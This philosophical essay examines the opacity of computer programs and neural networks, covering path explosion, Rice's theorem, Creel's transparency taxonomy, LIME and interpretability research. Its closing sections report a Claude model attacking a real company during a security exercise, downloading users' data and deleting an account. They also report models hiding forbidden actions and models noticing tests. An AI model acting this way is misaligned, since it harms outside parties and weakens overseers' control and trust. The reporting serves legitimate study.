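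If one line in ten were a branch, a program of 1,000 lines, which is short for scientific software, would have 100 branches and 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion paths a second would take about 40 trillion years to test them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

Symons and Horner put the practical limit for testing every path at about 300 lines, which is slightly too high. A 300-line program has 2³⁰ paths, a little over a billion, not the hundred million they give. Testing them at one path a second would take 34 years instead of the five to ten they allow. But since every ten lines double the number of paths, the correction lowers the limit by only about 20 lines.

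Symons and Horner conclude that nobody can know how errors are distributed in a large program. An inspector who tests a random sample of bolts can estimate how many of the rest are faulty. With software, they argue, the sample may miss a part of the program where errors follow a different statistical pattern, or none at all. *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (2016) extends the argument to any finite being, however fast, limited only by mathematics, the speed of light and the lifetime of the universe.

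In practice, people can leave some paths untested. Symons and Horner note that nobody needs to know how a car's airbag software behaves above 300 miles an hour. A pacemaker, however, could harm a patient if its software followed an untested path, so its designers typically keep the number of paths very low.

The count of 2¹⁰⁰ assumes that each branch can go either way regardless of the others, which is often false. If a program checks whether the margin is below 20,000 and later whether it is below 10,000, only three of the four combinations can occur. Real programs may therefore have far fewer possible paths than the formula gives, although loops can add many more.

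The 1,000-line program's 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths don't prevent an engineer from explaining a particular result, because any single run takes only one path. She needs to know which way the program went at each of 100 branches, and she might manage that in an afternoon if she had a record of the run. Creel warns, though, against treating one traceable path as knowledge of the whole program, because the path might be an easy one, such as one where the input immediately produces an error message.

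### Proofs and Rice's theorem

People can also learn about all of a program's paths without testing each one. Suppose the bank's program processes 100 applicants in a row and counts its approvals and refusals. It branches two ways for each applicant, so it has 2¹⁰⁰ paths. The bank can still be sure that the two counts will add up to 100 at the end, because both start at zero and each applicant adds one to exactly one of them, whichever way the program branches.

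This proof covers every path without anyone having to trace one. Durán and Formanek point out that mathematicians do something similar when they use induction to prove a fact about all the natural numbers, since nobody can inspect infinitely many numbers.

Symons and Horner discuss model checking, an automated version of this idea in which a program checks whether a description of another program's possible states meets a requirement. They reply that a complete description has at least as many paths as the program. They add that the method guarantees correctness only for programs in restricted languages, although people have used it to prove some device drivers correct. The checking tool is also software, and is too large for anyone to test every path through it.

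These difficulties limit automatic checking of arbitrary programs, but they don't rule out proofs in general. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote a C compiler called CompCert and proved that its translations preserve what the original programs do, using a computer to check the proof. Nobody could have established this by testing, since Symons and Horner estimate that the part of a C++ compiler that reads its input alone has at least 10⁴⁵ paths. People still have to trust the proof checker, and a proof covers only the property it is about, so the proof about the counts doesn't show that 20,000 is a sensible limit.

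Mathematics imposes one limit that no amount of time or skill can remove. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property of a program's input and output that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

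For example, suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program follows the lending rule. Someone who wanted to know whether a program P ever stops could write a new program that runs P, ignores its result, and then applies the rule to an applicant. The new program follows the rule if P stops, and never gives an answer if P doesn't. The procedure could therefore be used to find out whether any program stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

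Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that a particular program follows the rule, or an automatic checker that sometimes returns "don't know" or works only on a restricted class of programs. It also doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as whether it contains a subtraction.

Rice's theorem also has little to do with a program's size. A program of a few lines can search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and knowing whether it will ever stop requires knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. But a finished run is a finite series of steps, and the theorem does not prevent anyone from explaining its result.

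### Whether better engineering would help

Julian Newman, a critic of Humphreys, blames opacity on poor engineering rather than human limits. In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, he writes that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque". Its modules let people find and correct errors without following every path through the code. In his view, climate models are hard to analyse because their builders have not followed good engineering practice. Short cuts such as kludges save time at first but make the code harder to understand, correct and extend later, a problem software engineers call technical debt.

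As evidence, Newman cites a study by Li and colleagues of a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects within a single component. About 80 per cent of these multi-component defects were in 20 per cent of the components. This suggests that design has a big effect on how hard a system is to understand, and that engineers know where to start improving it.

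Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates its own opacity by hiding details on purpose. A programmer who uses a ready-made function to sort a list sees the sorted list but not the steps. The point is reasonable under Humphreys's weaker definition, which counts a process as opaque if anything relevant is unknown. It supports essential opacity less, since a programmer can often open the function and read it.

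Lenhard gives a better reason to doubt that engineering could solve the whole problem. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022) argues that people who build complex simulations can't entirely avoid using kludges or adjusting the model to fit, and that these practices make the modules less separate. If so, better engineering would make climate models less tangled, but some tangling would remain. Even a perfectly organised simulation would carry out more steps than anyone could check, though good organisation reduces how many need checking.

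### Access and surveyability

Durán and Formanek try to say more precisely what people lack when a process is opaque to them. They treat the process as a justification of its result, and its relevant elements as the steps of that justification. A person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer generates and discards them too quickly. Or she may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning she can't check the whole justification in the time she has.

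The two problems need different remedies. A log would have given the bank access to the margin of 15,000 that its program overwrote. A complete log of a climate simulation would also give modellers access to every step, but they could never read it all.

Durán and Formanek also ask what "impossible" means in the definition of essential opacity. Checking 10¹⁹ steps involves no logical contradiction, so it is possible in the loosest sense. They settle on a common-sense reading. Something is then impossible for people if it would take more time, space or mental capacity than they have. They accept that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people in this sense, but they think scientists can still be justified in believing the results of such a process if it is reliable.

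Their analysis also raises again the question of which steps are relevant, because a result can have more than one justification. Anyone can survey the short proof that the bank's two counts add up to 100 without surveying 2¹⁰⁰ paths one by one, which nobody could do. Counting a simulation's steps is therefore not enough to show that it is essentially opaque. Humphreys would also have to show that people cannot find a shorter justification that leaves out most of those steps. That may be true of some simulations, but he didn't establish it for simulations in general.

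### Who cannot know what

Schliesser stresses that opacity is relative to the person responsible, so calling a system opaque makes little sense without saying to whom. It also matters what that person wants to know.

| What someone wants to know | Who can't know it | In practice or in principle? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the loan program refused an applicant | The applicant and the teller | In practice | The code and a record of the run |
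| Which sub-model caused a climate model's error | Modellers, until they investigate | In practice | More runs, though some effects have no single source |
| What a 1,000-line program does on every path | Anyone who relies on testing alone | In principle, for any finite tester | Proofs of particular properties |
| Every step of a large simulation | Any human being | In principle, given human lifespans | Nothing, but people may not need every step |
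| Whether a program has a given behaviour, by one method that works for all programs | People and computers alike | In principle | Nothing, but proofs can settle individual cases |

Humphreys's argument is strongest for the fourth row. If transparency means knowing every step, scientists should stop insisting on it for large simulations. But the scientists who wanted to know why their model's temperatures were high needed a much more limited explanation, and they traced the cause to the model's clouds.

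Schliesser applies Humphreys's idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He writes that neither users nor engineers can examine the steps behind an answer in real time, and he doubts that they always could afterwards. Like a large simulation, a language model carries out too many steps for anyone to check one by one. Whether engineers can find shorter explanations of its answers depends on how good their methods are, not just on the number of steps.

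## Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Humphreys asked whether a person knows everything relevant about a computation, and for a large one the answer is nearly always no. Creel (2020) thought it more useful to ask what the person doesn't know, which might be the algorithm the system carries out, how the code implements it, or what happened in a particular run.

Knowing the algorithm, the code or the run can help people find artifacts, which are results caused by a fault or quirk of the system rather than by what it is meant to compute. Scientists often can't work out independently what a large program should have produced, so they can check the result only by examining how the program produced it.

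### Functional transparency

Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out. In the loan example, it means knowing that the program subtracts debt from income and refuses anyone with less than 20,000 left. Someone can know this without seeing the code.

Creel's main example of a system that may lack it is genetic programming, a technique loosely based on natural selection. The computer starts with a large pool of program fragments, combines them into whole programs and tests each one on a task set by a person. It then takes the programs that did best, randomly swaps and changes their fragments, and repeats the test. The final program may do the task well but be so long and unintuitive that nobody can tell what method it uses. Its makers know how they produced it and what general class of algorithm it belongs to, but not the algorithm itself.

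Hand-written programs can have the same problem if they contain many kludges. Suppose a programmer made the loan program treat any debt above 999,999 as zero, because an old data file used 9,999,999 to mean "no debt recorded". The bank would still describe the program as subtracting debt from income, but an applicant with an income of 60,000 and a debt of 1.2 million would get a loan.

### Structural transparency

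Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements the algorithm. A programmer can read every line she wrote and still lack this knowledge, because she may be wrong about what the code does. Creel gives the example of Python's ready-made integration functions, which accept several types of data but may not treat them all as the programmer expects, and which return a number without any warning.

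The loan program could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a programmer rewrites it in C to work in thousands, computing margin = income / 1000 − debt / 1000 and comparing the result with 20. When C divides one whole number by another, it drops the remainder. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 30,900 has a margin of 19,100, so the program should refuse her. Instead it computes 50 − 30 = 20 and approves her.

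A scientific example comes from the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study how the universe expands. Creel reports that its scientists compared two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding and integration errors that nobody in the field had known about. But her source, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (Krause, Eifler and colleagues, 2017), describes a comparison of two larger programs of the team's own, one of which calls CLASS and the other CAMB. The first few comparisons "uncovered actual coding errors", and later ones led the team to check numerical details such as the accuracy of integration. The paper doesn't report errors in CLASS or CAMB.

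The example still supports her point. A difference between the final results showed that something was wrong, but not where, so Krause and colleagues compared intermediate outputs, such as distances and growth factors, and varied each of 27 parameters while holding the other 26 fixed.

### Run transparency

Run transparency means knowing what happened in one particular run, including its hardware and data. Creel gives the example of balloon-borne telescopes that measure the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the telescopes' electronics, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Nobody could discover this by studying the algorithm or the code, since both are correct. Engineers use special circuits that resist such flips and can detect and repair them.

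A single flipped bit could also change the loan program's decision. The computer stores the refused applicant's margin of 15,000 in binary, where the digit worth 16,384 is a 0. If a cosmic ray changed that digit to a 1, the margin would become 31,384 and the program would approve her.

Creel's other example is less clearly about a run. Some courts use computer-generated risk scores when they set bail or sentences, and the scores often depend on how many times the defendant has been arrested. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the scores will be biased. Creel classifies this as a problem of run transparency because examining the algorithm or the code wouldn't reveal the bias. But a complete record of one defendant's run wouldn't reveal it either, since it would show only a number of arrests and a score. The bias affects every run that uses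 the arrest data, and someone would have to study how the police produced that data to discover it.

### Whether each kind can exist alone

Creel claims that a person can know the algorithm, the code or the run without knowing the other two. She disagrees with Humphreys, who thought that someone who could break a process into acceptable steps would also understand its algorithm. There are six combinations to test.

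| What someone knows | What she doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Code | An auditor who has heard from the programmer how the loan program works, but can't read C |
| Algorithm | Run | The same auditor, after the program has overwritten the applicant's margin |
| Code | Run | The programmer, if nobody kept a log |
| Run | Code | An engineer who has a record of every value in memory, but not the source code |
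| Run | Algorithm | A researcher who has all of a large network's activations for one photograph |
| Code | Algorithm | Disputed |

The last combination is difficult because, if structural transparency means knowing how the code implements a particular algorithm, it's hard to see how someone could have it without knowing which algorithm that is. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, also doubts that the two kinds of knowledge are always separate, since a program's source code can often describe its algorithm acceptably.

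Creel's example of a small neural network, whose units someone can trace without understanding why it works, doesn't show that all three kinds of transparency are independent. That person knows only the parts and their connections, not how they bring about the algorithm, and so lacks structural transparency too by Creel's own definition. The example does show that people can know a system's parts without knowing its algorithm, which is enough to answer Humphreys.

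The exception makes little difference in practice. An engineer who suspects a flipped bit needs a record of the run, and a better description of the algorithm won't help her.

### Simulatability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The loan program easily meets this standard. But no type of model is always simulatable, and a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers still use the idea. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limited the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

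Creel considers this an improvement on Humphreys's account because it sets a time limit and counts calculations instead of lines of code. She objects, however, that following one path doesn't make the whole model transparent. A decision tree that asks each applicant 20 yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints. A clerk could follow one applicant's path in a minute and know almost nothing about how the tree treats everyone else.

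Lipton noticed this feature of decision trees and suggested that simulatability may have two types, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of a single calculation. Creel's objection applies only to the second. If simulatability instead required a person to follow every path, Creel argues, she could know she had covered them all only if she had a map of how the parts of the program fit together, and she would then already have structural transparency.

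### LIME

Many methods try to explain a system's decisions after it has made them. One of the best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They imagine a system that diagnoses a patient with flu. LIME gives the doctor a short list of reasons, in which sneezing and headache count in favour of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

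To produce such a list, LIME first makes many variants of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the original system on each variant and records the output. It then fits a much simpler model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to these outputs. The simple model's weights are the ones that minimise the total, over all the variants, of

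closeness to the original case × (system's output − simple model's output)²

LIME gives the most weight to variants that closely resemble the original case, and it limits how many features it lists. For the refused loan applicant, it would vary her income around 50,000 and her debt around 35,000. Its output would show that higher income favours approval, that higher debt favours refusal, and that the two matter about equally.

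Creel says that LIME provides a type of functional transparency by giving people access to the parts of the algorithm that mattered for one decision. The loan program gives reason to doubt this. The two algorithms for the bank's rule, only one of which computes a margin, give the same answer for every applicant. LIME uses only the answers, so with the same variants it would produce the same explanation for both. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the program carries out, and LIME can't reveal that.

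Creel acknowledges that the diagnostic system never builds LIME's simple model, and she calls the result an "ersatz explanation". Later researchers also treat LIME as imitation. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the simple model is meant to "imitate the output" of the system. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) judges such models by how closely they reproduce the original system's outputs, without using any knowledge of its internal workings.

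LIME instead provides partial knowledge of what the system computes, namely which inputs affect its output near a given case and in which direction. This knowledge is closer to Marr's top level than to his middle level, which Creel compares to functional transparency. It does not clearly fit any of her three kinds of transparency.

The imitation can also be inaccurate. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used explanations of credit models to predict the models' decisions. A false positive was a case that matched the explanation for a positive decision but received a negative one from the model. LIME's false positive rates on three sets of credit data were about 20, 16 and 3 per cent. This is a demanding test, since LIME is meant to be accurate only near the case it explains. But a refused applicant might well expect the reasons she receives to apply to other people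 too. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the method's many variants, reports that LIME's explanations can change considerably when someone reruns it on the same case.

Even so, an imitation of a program can reveal that the program relies on artifacts in its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on posts it had not trained on. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. People could tell from this that the program would do badly on posts from other sources, even if they didn't know its algorithm.

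### DeepDream's dumbbells

Creel's second example is DeepDream, a visualisation tool that three Google employees described in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). It generates images that show what a neural network responds to when it recognises an object. The computer starts with random noise and repeatedly changes it to strengthen the network's response for a chosen object, such as a dumbbell. In the resulting pictures, the dumbbells had parts of human arms attached. The Google team suspected that none of the network's training images showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

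The team regarded the arms as an artifact. Creel points out that this was a judgement about what a dumbbell is. People make dumbbells to lift them, so someone could argue that a lifting arm belongs to the concept. Researchers who want to remove the arms typically retrain the network with more pictures of dumbbells without arms, because they can't easily tell which group of units to change.

According to Creel, the pictures increased run transparency by revealing a feature of the training data. But they don't explain any particular run in which the network classified a photograph, because the computer generated them from the network's weights, which are the same in every such run. A finding about a run would be, for example, that the network labelled one photograph of a bare arm as a dumbbell because of a particular group of activations.

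Creel's classification is defensible in the sense that training is also a run, of the training program, with the training images as input. However, the pictures are direct evidence only about the trained network. It was a guess that the training images never showed dumbbells without arms, though someone could check by looking through those images.

It's also uncertain how much the pictures reveal about the network. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, shows an unrecognisable image that a network confidently classified as a bell pepper. Researchers get recognisable pictures by adding constraints that favour natural-looking images, so the pictures partly reflect those constraints. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed ordinary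 images. They also found that ordinary networks process visualisations very differently from natural images. A researcher who sees arms in a visualisation should therefore test the network on real photographs of arms and dumbbells before drawing conclusions.

### A rival taxonomy

Another taxonomy, from Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (2022), handles the dumbbell example more neatly by distinguishing three components of a machine learning system: the training data, the procedure that learns from the data, and the resulting model. Each can be opaque independently of the others. On this view, the arms in the pictures are a fact about the trained model, and the lack of pictures of dumbbells without arms is a fact about the training data. The bias in the courts' risk scores also falls under the data.

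They call difficulty in understanding any of these components access opacity, and add two other kinds. Semantic opacity occurs when people can't attach a meaning to the information a system has learned or to the steps of its reasoning. A network's weight of 1.93, for example, may have no meaning beyond helping to reduce errors. Link opacity occurs when scientists can't learn from a system what they need to know about the thing it models. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree just as opaque as a neural network, because neither shows the biological mechanism.

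Facchini and Termine criticise Creel for focusing on how systems work inside and neglecting what people in other fields need to know. The criticism is fair if her scheme is supposed to cover everything people mean by opacity. But Creel was trying to explain what people fail to understand about computations. She can leave link opacity out, because the biologist's problem would remain even if the biologist understood the computation perfectly. Creel would gain more from adopting Facchini and Termine's distinction between the data, the training procedure and the trained model, and she invites others to subdivide her categories.

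### Transitory variables and neurons

Creel concludes that Humphreys, Lenhard and Winsberg were too pessimistic because the kinds of transparency they hoped for relied too heavily on things that were often "difficult to salvage, like transitory variables, or insufficiently explanatory, like neurons". By neurons she means the units of a neural network.

Her diagnosis is that people often can't recover the values a program held only briefly while it ran, and that a network's units don't explain much even when people can examine them. Either claim could be true without the other. The refused applicant's margin of 15,000 explains her refusal completely, but the program has overwritten it. In the small loan network, an engineer could easily save the value of hidden unit A, which was 125 for the same applicant, but this number alone wouldn't explain why the network refused her.

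Different evidence would count against each claim. If engineers can reliably record or recreate a program's intermediate values, those values are not so hard to recover. And if researchers can explain a network's behaviour by pointing to particular units or groups of units, then units are more explanatory than Creel suggests.

### Training procedures and trained networks

Later philosophers have used Creel's scheme to say what people don't know about neural networks. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, notes that people don't know which algorithm a network's weights carry out, so they can't know how the weights carry it out. This is true even though the network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with access can inspect all of its weights. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) also concludes that these networks lack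 functional and structural transparency.

By contrast, people know both the algorithm of the training procedure and how the code brings it about. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that students in a first machine learning course often write such a procedure themselves. Lipton, however, denied in 2016 that deep learning had "algorithmic transparency", meaning transparency of the learning procedure, because he was asking for more than knowledge of the steps. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single best solution, but nobody could guarantee in advance that the usual methods for training deep networks would work on a new problem. People can therefore know exactly what a training procedure does without knowing why it works so well.

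Duede and Davey also use a mathematical proof to show that a trained network's opacity isn't just a matter of size. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their program took more than a month to check 1,834 diagrams, and no mathematician could check the whole proof by hand. But Appel and Haken knew the algorithm and the code, and could in principle say at any moment which diagram the program was checking and how. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has never misjudged whether four colours are enough for a diagram, and that approves all 1,834 in about a minute. A mathematician might be able to tell which diagram the network was processing, but generally not how it reached its verdict.

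Duede goes further and says that nobody can know a deep network's algorithm, because the network developed it during training without a person specifying it. That reason doesn't show that the algorithm is unknowable. Nobody chose the weights of the simple perceptron trained on the bank's past decisions either, yet anyone who sees its two weights and its threshold can work out that it follows the bank's rule.

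## What the builders of neural networks can explain

Anyone can read a perceptron's two weights, but the networks behind chatbots have billions. The people who build those networks are presumably best placed to explain how they reach their answers, because they have the weights, the training code and the training data, and can run almost any experiment they like.

### What builders specify

Builders choose a network's layout, or architecture, and its training data. They also choose an objective, a formula that scores the network's errors. Finally, they choose an optimiser, such as gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to improve the score. For the bank's loan network, the objective might penalise decisions that differ from the correct ones in the bank's records.

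The builders of a neural network do not specify the procedure that its trained weights carry out, so they can print the formula for a hidden unit without knowing what the unit is for.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, all of which Lillicrap and Kording could inspect, but they knew nobody who could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

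They suspect that the trained network has no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. People have long tried to summarise the game in instructional books, but any small set of rules leaves out much that would help a player do better. A network that plays Go well has to reflect that complexity.

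Recognising objects is complicated for a similar reason. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a network has to learn each one from its data. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. People could not understand even the shrunken networks.

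This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a short account of everything a large network can do. It is a weaker reason to doubt that anyone can explain a single answer, because what a network has learned about balloons may play no part when it labels one photograph a cat. Lillicrap and Kording also set a high standard for understanding. They think a useful description of a trained network would let programmers write such a network without training it. People often explain single events without meeting that standard, as with the dropped telephone call.

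### Whether the recipe explains an answer

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people understand neural networks best through the recipe that produces them. The recipe is useful to anyone who wants to build or change a network, but it is the same for every input, so it can't explain why the network labeled one photograph a cat and another a dog.

Suppose the bank trains its loan network twice, from different random starting weights. One version approves an applicant with a margin of 19,900 and the other refuses her. Both came from the same recipe, so the recipe alone doesn't explain her refusal. If the bank added the starting weights and the order of the examples to the recipe, anyone could reproduce the network exactly, but they still wouldn't know how it reached its decision.

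The recipe is better at explaining general tendencies. If the bank's records contained almost no self-employed applicants, that could explain why the network often makes mistakes about them. The training photographs could similarly explain the arms on DeepDream's dumbbells, if the Google team guessed correctly about those photographs.

### Kroll's case that builders can explain their systems

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that builders can explain far more than they admit. He thinks engineers who say they cannot understand an algorithm are thinking about it "too mechanistically".

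Before a bank uses a neural network for lending, somebody has to decide that it is good enough, and others can ask for that person's reasons and criticise them. Kroll calls this kind of knowledge intensional understanding, which covers what the designers wanted the system to do, how they designed it to do that, and why they chose that design over the alternatives. People can also study a system's inputs, outputs and effects on the world, which he calls extensional understanding.

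Kroll's example is COMPAS, a program that scores arrested people in the United States on their risk of being arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. He notes that this followed mathematically from the groups' different arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same for everybody.

Suppose 60 per cent of people with a high score are arrested again, and 20 per cent of people with a low score, whichever group they belong to. In one group of 100 people, 60 have high scores. Of the 56 who are not arrested again, 24 had a high score, or 43 per cent. In another group of 100, only 30 have high scores. Of the 68 who are not arrested again, 12 had a high score, or 18 per cent. The scores mean the same in both groups, but the first group has a much higher rate of false alarms. People can understand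 this without knowing how the program calculates its scores.

Kroll thinks builders choose to remain ignorant of the rest. Advertising companies often can't say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, and he thinks they could have designed their systems to answer that question but didn't because the systems make money anyway. He accepts that learned systems are generally "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level", but he blames builders who apply machine learning to data without asking what the result should capture, and he calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

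Kroll's approach can fully explain what a system is for, but only partly how it works in general. The designers can describe how they built it, and measurements can show which inputs go with which outputs, but two different algorithms can give the same output for every input. The approach mostly leaves open why the system gave a particular output. Kroll accepts this because he would rather have builders disclose their assumptions, and their reasons for thinking a system adequate, than explain each thing it does.

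The claim about choice is convincing for the bank. It could use its written rule instead of a network, so if it can't explain its refusals, that is its own choice. But nobody knows how to write a program by hand that converses as well as a chatbot. A company that wants one has to train it, and its engineers can't get a full explanation just by choosing to have one. The company is still responsible for using a system it doesn't fully understand, but that doesn't show that anyone can fully understand it.

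### Looking inside a trained network

The builders of neural networks can inspect every part of them but don't yet fully understand how they work. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's interpretability research, describes it as surprising that "nobody really knows how [large language models] work internally". *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the activity of every unit, the training rule and all the training examples, yet still have to ask what it would mean to understand such a network.

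Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained network by finding its working parts and how they interact. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions describe how much remains to be done.

In 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, a method that explains one answer at a time. Researchers first train a more readable model to imitate parts of the original network. Its components are features, patterns of activation that tend to accompany a recognisable subject, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They draw these contributions as a graph and remove the small ones. Finally, they change the activations that correspond to these features in the original network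 and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers substituted features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They reported that their graphs of such interactions gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

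The graphs did not explain attention, the process by which a language model moves information from one word to another. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated a case that depends on it. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they began each question with a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

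To decide how much information to move, the network computes a list of numbers called a query for the word receiving it and another list called a key for each word that might supply it. It then multiplies the two lists term by term and adds the products:

score = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + q₃k₃ + …

Features contribute to both lists, so researchers can divide a score into contributions from pairs of features, one for each list. Suppose the correct answer scores 2 and the wrong answer scores 0. The network uses exponentials to turn scores into shares of attention, so the correct answer gets e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 88 per cent. If another pair of features contributes −3, the correct answer's score falls to −1 and its share to about 27 per cent.

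Goel and colleagues found such a pair, in which harm-detection features on the key side combined with refusal features on the query side to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

This is a mechanistic explanation, and the experiment shows that the feature made a difference. It accounts for a general tendency and for many individual wrong answers. However, it covers one narrow behaviour in a model that is now old, and Goel and colleagues presented it as preliminary. An accuracy of 48 per cent is also about what guessing would give, so the figure alone doesn't show whether the network had computed the right answer but didn't output it.

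### Why two research teams changed direction

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of networks. The team now picks problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and that its skills give it an advantage in solving, and it measures its progress with experiments.

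That July, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had explained part of the reason in an interview with Robert Wiblin. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Models had turned out to be messy, and he didn't think anyone could realistically understand them well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. He still thought partial understanding was worth having. In his introduction, Wiblin suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help, as long as people also used other methods.

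The other reason was that simple methods often did better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the announcement, Nanda discussed Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could sometimes detect that it was being tested. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a network's activations, had been more useful in those tests than more elaborate techniques. He concluded that researchers should try their methods on tasks where they can measure success.

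Some people thought this was a mistake. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers have to beat simpler methods on a measurable task, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it helped anyone understand the network. That is a real risk, though a team that never tests its explanations may not notice when they are wrong.

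Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had mainly been trying to break networks down into understandable components and describe how those components interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but he mostly emphasises new needs. Models had become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what models wrote might miss more. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why.

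Both teams still look inside networks. Anthropic's newer tools are meant to identify what a model's activations represent without tracing every step. One, the natural language autoencoder, uses a version of Claude trained to translate activations into readable text. Another starts from a Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. If the loan network's refusal score is B − A, the table is −1 for A and 1 for B. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that averages such tables over many positions in a text to identify which concepts a layer represents. Some positions added mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey grouped similar activations and largely discarded the groups that gave poor results. The improved version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

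These tools can be wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that a natural language autoencoder may describe thoughts the model didn't have, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but that they aren't reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour to a cause

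In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The incidents happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

During an exercise involving a fictional company, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. To find out why, the investigators took the record of the exercise up to a certain point, changed something in it, and had the model continue from there many times.

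| Change to the record | How often the model accessed or attacked the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made no clear difference, since the model had already written that the company was real. The investigators had found a cause in the model's context, but not how the network turned that context into an attack. In Kroll's terms, this is extensional understanding, and they could get it only because they had the full record and could rerun the model.

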